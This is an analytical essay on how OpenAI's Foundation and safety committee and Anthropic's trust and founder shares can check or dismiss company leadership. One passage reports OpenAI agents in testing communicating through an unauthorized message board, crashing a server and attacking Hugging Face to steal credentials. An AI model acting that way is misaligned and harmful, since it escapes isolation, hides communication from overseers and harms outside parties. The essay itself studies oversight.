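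If OpenAI listed its shares, it would probably be a controlled company under exchange rules, because the Foundation alone elects Group's directors. It could then skip the requirement for an independent majority. The agreements with the attorneys general would still require one, but under a looser test of independence.

Altman's investments are another problem for the board. Mint reported that he recently asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, where he has a large part of his wealth, and sought its backing for the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which he owns shares. He has no direct stake in OpenAI. That removes one reason to push for profit, but it means he can gain more from a deal between OpenAI and a company he has invested in than from OpenAI's success.

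### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation has its strongest power over daily business through its Safety and Security Committee. Kolter chairs the committee, and D'Angelo and Christiano are members. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, or stop it from releasing a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Under the agreements, the committee's chair can't sit on Group's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information Group's directors get.

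The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had "two times" formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said it met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. *Who Can Say No?* asks whether anyone has ever used a power to stop, and by that test these requests count for much more than a clause in a charter. But Kolter didn't say which models were involved or what had worried the committee, so it is impossible to tell whether the delays prevented anything serious.

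In May 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing before release started using an unauthorized message board to communicate. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. Around 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stole internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to discover that its models were responsible.

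Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. It has authority over both the development and release of models, so it could probably have stopped the tests if it had known. The two formal delays came at release, when the company has a decision to bring to the committee. The tests needed no such decision, so the committee depended on staff to warn it. The 2023 directors had a similar problem with safety reviews.

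Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee can find things out for itself. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee Group. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, mainly for its charitable work, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

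Under the agreement with California, Group must lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks people, it is probably because the directors haven't asked for them. The committee may also have more help than outsiders know about, since OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

OpenAI's written safety rules also lag behind the new structure. Its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025 and doesn't mention that the committee belongs to the nonprofit or that it can stop a release. In May 2026, to comply with California and European law, OpenAI published a narrower document that mostly covers models it releases to outsiders. OpenAI can be fined in California for breaching that document. The attack on Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI was still using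 internally, which the Preparedness Framework covers but the newer document largely doesn't.

OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, after judging that the model might have critical hacking abilities. It promised new safeguards and released Astra in early September. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final word on releases like this one and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the security incidents.

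Christiano, who joined the committee a few days later, is hard to describe as friendly to management. He led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, until he left in 2021. In his statement, he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He added that his appointment was not an endorsement and that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. He can ask better technical questions than most, but as a single part-time director he still needs people to bring him the facts.

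In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published a letter they had sent to the board and the company's safety committees, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. They had asked the company to pause work on models whose design would make them harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns, and agreed that it should preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to write to the directors.

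### The case for the structure

OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards as deliberate, arguing that sharing directors lets the mission and the company's commercial success "advance together" and keeps governance from fragmenting. The argument has some merit, because the nine shared directors hear about the business at Group's meetings. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would know less and might clash with Group over every decision. OpenAI also calls the arrangement the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. It has a point when compared with Meta or SpaceX, where a safety committee would answer to directors whom the founder can replace, since Altman can't replace the Foundation's directors on his own.

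The attorneys general defend the outcome mainly by comparing it with OpenAI's first plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost its oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired outside lawyers and financial advisers for her review. She described the result as a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Not For Private Gain agreed that the new structure was a substantial improvement on the first plan, though it was also a large step down from the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business.

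In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of the conditions and found clear evidence that OpenAI was complying with five. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because there was no public information to the contrary. It thought OpenAI might already be breaching three others, which require it to consider only the mission on safety issues, support the Foundation with staff and keep an independent majority on the board. The group opposed the restructuring, so it may be inclined to see breaches. The attorneys general have access to more information through regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, and Bracy reports that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company.

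OpenAI's lawyers also told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, although Bloomberg had reported that investors in one of those funding rounds wanted more shares than OpenAI had to sell. SoftBank, which had invested $30 billion, could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. When OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed". Investors put another $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, so the Foundation's power to replace the board doesn't seem to have deterred them.

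## Anthropic's trust, founders and board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. No trustee is a director, whereas nine of the 11 people on the OpenAI Foundation's board also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to supervise. Anthropic's other three directors include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, who also chairs the board. Since the company listed in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled the election to those three seats.

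### Five classes of shares

Anthropic disclosed the arrangement in the prospectus it filed on 26 October as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table follows Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and takes the details of Class E from Financial Express.

| Share class | Who holds it | Share of the general vote | Special power | Claim on profits |
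|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | None | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's charitable fund | None, except where the law requires | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

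The general vote elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. It warned buyers that they generally wouldn't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

The founders' majority is new. In September 2026 Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that under the previous charter, ordinary shareholders elected the two Amodeis and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. A general shareholder vote now fills all three seats. The preferred shareholders could have replaced Razavi with someone tougher on management, but the founders now decide who holds her seat.

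Amazon and Google have no say over the board either, although *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) put their holdings at 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock. They could put pressure on the board only through their contracts to supply computing power and financing.

### How the trust got four seats

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, possibly soon, and saw few limits on the companies developing it. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the public's interests against profit, but if only investors elected them, investors might vote out directors who did so at their expense. The trust lets people who don't gain from a higher share price elect a majority of the directors.

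The trust's share of the board seats grew in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older charter that set the final stage for the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. A commenter on the post cites a total of $13.7 billion raised by November 2024. If so, the majority would have been due by about July 2025, unless the board delayed its formal determination. The clause gave the existing directors some influence over when they would lose their majority.

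According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, well inside the four-year limit. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan of Novartis. By loops's count, he was the trust's fourth director, joining Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October.

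With that seat empty, the board had six directors, three of whom the trust had elected. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So if Razavi had sided with the Amodeis on whether to release a model, they would have won the vote, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

### Who chooses the trustees

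The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

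Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Like the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, they answer mostly to each other. According to the lawyers' 2023 description, the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's rules, but this does not help when a trustee follows the rules and is merely timid.

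Three trustees are a majority, so someone who wanted a compliant board could try to win over three trustees instead of four directors. But the trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so unlike directors who do, they don't profit when its valuation rises and have less reason to approve a profitable release. They may still care about prestige or about keeping the company's goodwill.

A more common criticism is that the trustees know too little about the dangers they are meant to guard against. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, were among Anthropic's first five trustees, but both had left by 2024. Stein-Perlman, who has followed AI companies' safety commitments for years, found the loss of the trust's two AI safety experts worrying if nobody with similar expertise replaced them. Mowshowitz still thinks the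 trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

This criticism has some merit, but trustees mainly pick directors and advise, and judging people well may matter more for that than technical knowledge. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Turnover may be the bigger weakness, since only Shah remains of the original five, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom the trust appointed early in 2026, was no longer a trustee by October. New trustees have to learn most of what they know about the company from its executives or from Shah.

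### How the board could dismiss Dario Amodei

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust exercises its power through the directors it elects and removes. The board makes the decision, which normally takes four votes if all seven directors attend.

The outcome depends on Razavi's view and on whether the trust has filled its seats. The table uses the same assumption as for OpenAI, that each director who isn't certain to back the chief executive has a 70% chance of voting for dismissal, independently of the others.

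| Trust seats filled | Directors certain to back Amodei | Votes needed from the others | Chance of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The two Amodeis | 4 of 5 | 53% |
| 4 | The Amodeis and Razavi | 4 of 4 | 24% |
| 3 | The Amodeis and Razavi | 4, with only 3 available | 0% |
| 3 | The two Amodeis | 4 of 4 | 24% |

An empty trust seat is therefore a serious problem. While Kreps's seat was vacant, the trust's directors could not have removed Dario Amodei without a vote from Razavi or one of the Amodeis. If both Amodeis had stepped aside from the vote, the trust's directors would have held three of the four remaining votes, which would have been enough.

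If all four board seats the trust appoints are filled and one of those directors refuses to dismiss Amodei, the trustees could replace that director. Only the trust can remove its own directors without cause, so neither the founders nor the public could easily stop the trustees. Three trustees could make the change if the trust uses the same majority rule for directors as for choosing trustees. With four trustees in office, any two could block it. If the trust filled its vacant trustee seat, blocking would take three.

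If each trustee independently had a 70% chance of agreeing, at least three of four would agree 65% of the time, and at least three of five would agree 84% of the time. Four directors would all agree only 24% of the time. The trustee figures are too high, because trustees talk to each other and would first need to find a new director who was willing to dismiss Amodei and had time to study the case.

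According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, and Mowshowitz also describes that seat as "trickier" than the rest. If the founders or their allies on the board controlled that approval, the trust could freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority. Whoever has to approve the fourth director could decide the outcome of a dispute over the chief executive.

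Amodei would stay on the board if he were dismissed as chief executive, because the founders elect his seat. His sister would still chair the board unless the directors replaced her.

The other founders run much of the company. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, Tom Brown is in charge of computing, Sam McCandlish is chief architect, Christopher Olah leads research into how models work internally, and Jack Clark heads the Anthropic Institute. The seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes. If they resigned together, the trustees could face much the same choice as OpenAI's directors did when most of the staff threatened to leave.

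There is no public record of Anthropic's trust removing a director, or of its directors outvoting Amodei on anything important. The trustees may have been satisfied, or may have settled disagreements privately. But nobody has publicly used or tested the power to overrule him, and OpenAI's safety committee has the better record by the test in *Who Can Say No?*

### What the founders control

Each founder who remains in the founders' company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so a decision takes four of the seven. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split the same way as the Class A shareholders' votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei need the votes of two of the other five founders for a majority.

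The Amodei siblings need fewer votes from other founders as founders leave. With five founders left, three votes decide, so the siblings need one more. With three left, two votes decide, so they could control 50.1% of the general vote on their own. The founders' share lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. Six or four founders could split evenly, and public shareholders would then effectively decide how the founders' share is voted. That could suddenly give public shareholders a say in who fills three board seats.

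The founders' majority gives them less control than Musk has at SpaceX, where the board can't dismiss him without the votes attached to his own class of shares. Anthropic's founders can't stop four directors from dismissing the chief executive, but they can decide who holds the other three seats and so make sure that any dismissal needs all four of the trust's directors.

Anthropic's stated reason is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's other report, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, gave the purpose as insulating them from outside shareholder pressure. The usual case for founder control applies here too, except that seven people share the power that Zuckerberg and Musk each hold alone. Four of the seven might stop a founder who was behaving recklessly, but people who have worked together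 for more than a decade may share blind spots.

Supporters of founder control can point to returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the gains, since founders of the most promising companies are probably best placed to demand them. The figures also don't measure harm to anyone except shareholders.

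A common objection is that the founders' voting power is no longer tied to their financial stake. They own roughly an eighth of the issued stock between them, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their share. That would leave them with under 3%, compared with Zuckerberg's 13% of Meta, so they would bear even less of the loss from a bad decision than he does. The pledges weaken their motive to chase profit, which may be good for safety, but also weaken a reason to avoid expensive mistakes. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, and that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

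Shareholders can also press for caution, and founders with enough control to ignore impatient investors can ignore cautious ones too. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at its meetings for years.

The Amodeis' family tie makes their control easier to criticize. Many companies separate the chair from the chief executive so that the person running the board's meetings can supervise the person running the company. A sister who is also the president can't do that convincingly, whatever her abilities. Any directors who wanted to discuss dismissing her brother would need a way to meet without her help.

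Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts controlled companies. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trust's power is meant to keep the board independent of management, but it also allows an executive to join the committee. Shivdasani and Yermack found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive was on the nominating committee, and a chief executive's sister might have a similar effect.

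Her seat on the committee can do only limited damage, because the trust elects a majority of directors whatever the committee recommends. Notice of a new trustee gives her a chance to argue against a candidate before the trustees vote, but not a veto. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters. The founders would control the three other seats even if the committee were fully independent, so using the exemption gains the company little and invites suspicion. Anthropic doesn't use the same freedom for its audit and pay committees, which have only independent members, according to Financial Express.

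Once the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. If the three seats open to ordinary shareholders fall in different groups, a hostile bidder would need at least two annual elections to win them all. It would still face the trust's majority. Anthropic has long worried about its technology falling into the wrong hands, which is a reason to slow a takeover. If the trust's directors also became removable only for cause, the trust would find it much harder to replace a director reluctant to dismiss a chief executive in time for the dismissal to go ahead.

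### Ending the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement experimental and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The share of votes required would rise as the trust gained seats. loops found no such override in the charter in force in early October 2026 and concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not then published.

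One report puts the threshold for ending the trust at 85% of the voting power. If that is correct, and the founders' special share counts, the other shareholders can't end the trust without the founders, because together they have only about 39% of the votes. The founders couldn't do it alone either, because their special and ordinary shares add up to about 61%. They would need another 24 points, or roughly 61% of the remaining votes.

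The founders would have a veto for now even without the special share, since they own about 22% of the Class A stock and just over 15% is enough to block an 85% vote. But giving away 80% of their shares would leave them with about 4.5%. The special share lets them make those donations and keep the veto.

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, they don't need outside investors to do it. The employees with the most Class E votes, who have pledged the most stock to charity, may care more about the mission than a typical investor, but they also work for the founders. At OpenAI, an alliance of chief executive and staff reversed Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. On his reading, a similar alliance at Anthropic could overrule the trustees by voting.

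The founders also have something to gain from ending the trust. If its four seats passed to the general vote, the founders' 50.1% would let them elect the whole board, and the new directors could use their first meeting to reinstate a chief executive whom the trust's directors had just dismissed. Anthropic says that its plans for the end of the trust's stock are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but that purpose leaves them a lot of discretion.

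The legal scholars Fried and Reiter argued in 2026 that guardians who can override investors are dangerous, and they favour a clause that lets investors remove them. Their evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 board and from Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories, and several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever in response. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local partner that continued the sales. The board sued Unilever, and the two sides settled.

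The Ben & Jerry's case shows that guardians can be expensive for an owner who can't replace them. It is weaker evidence that guardians have too much power, because Unilever got its way over Israel. In a later lawsuit, the independent board alleged that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, in 2025 over his support for the company's mission, without the consultation that the merger agreement required. Unilever disputed this. Either way, the board couldn't keep the chief executive it wanted. OpenAI's directors dismissed theirs, but he was reinstated five days later. Anthropic's trust has more power on paper than the Ben & Jerry's board had, since it elects a majority of the company's directors, who choose the chief executive.

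If the founders have to agree to its use, Anthropic's override doesn't give investors the protection that Fried and Reiter want, because it would protect them only when their interests matched the founders'. Even if the trustees chose disastrous directors and every outside shareholder wanted those directors removed, the founders could keep the trust in place, perhaps because the directors suited them.

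A high threshold is supposed to limit the override to cases where the trustees are plainly wrong. It works well for a trust that has become corrupt or incompetent, because almost everybody would want to end it. But suppose the trust's directors delay a model that would earn tens of billions of dollars because they think it might be dangerous. Investors would lose money, many employees' shares would lose value, and the founders might sincerely believe the model was safe. Nearly all of them could vote to end the trust for doing what Anthropic created it to do, and the people the model might harm would have no vote.
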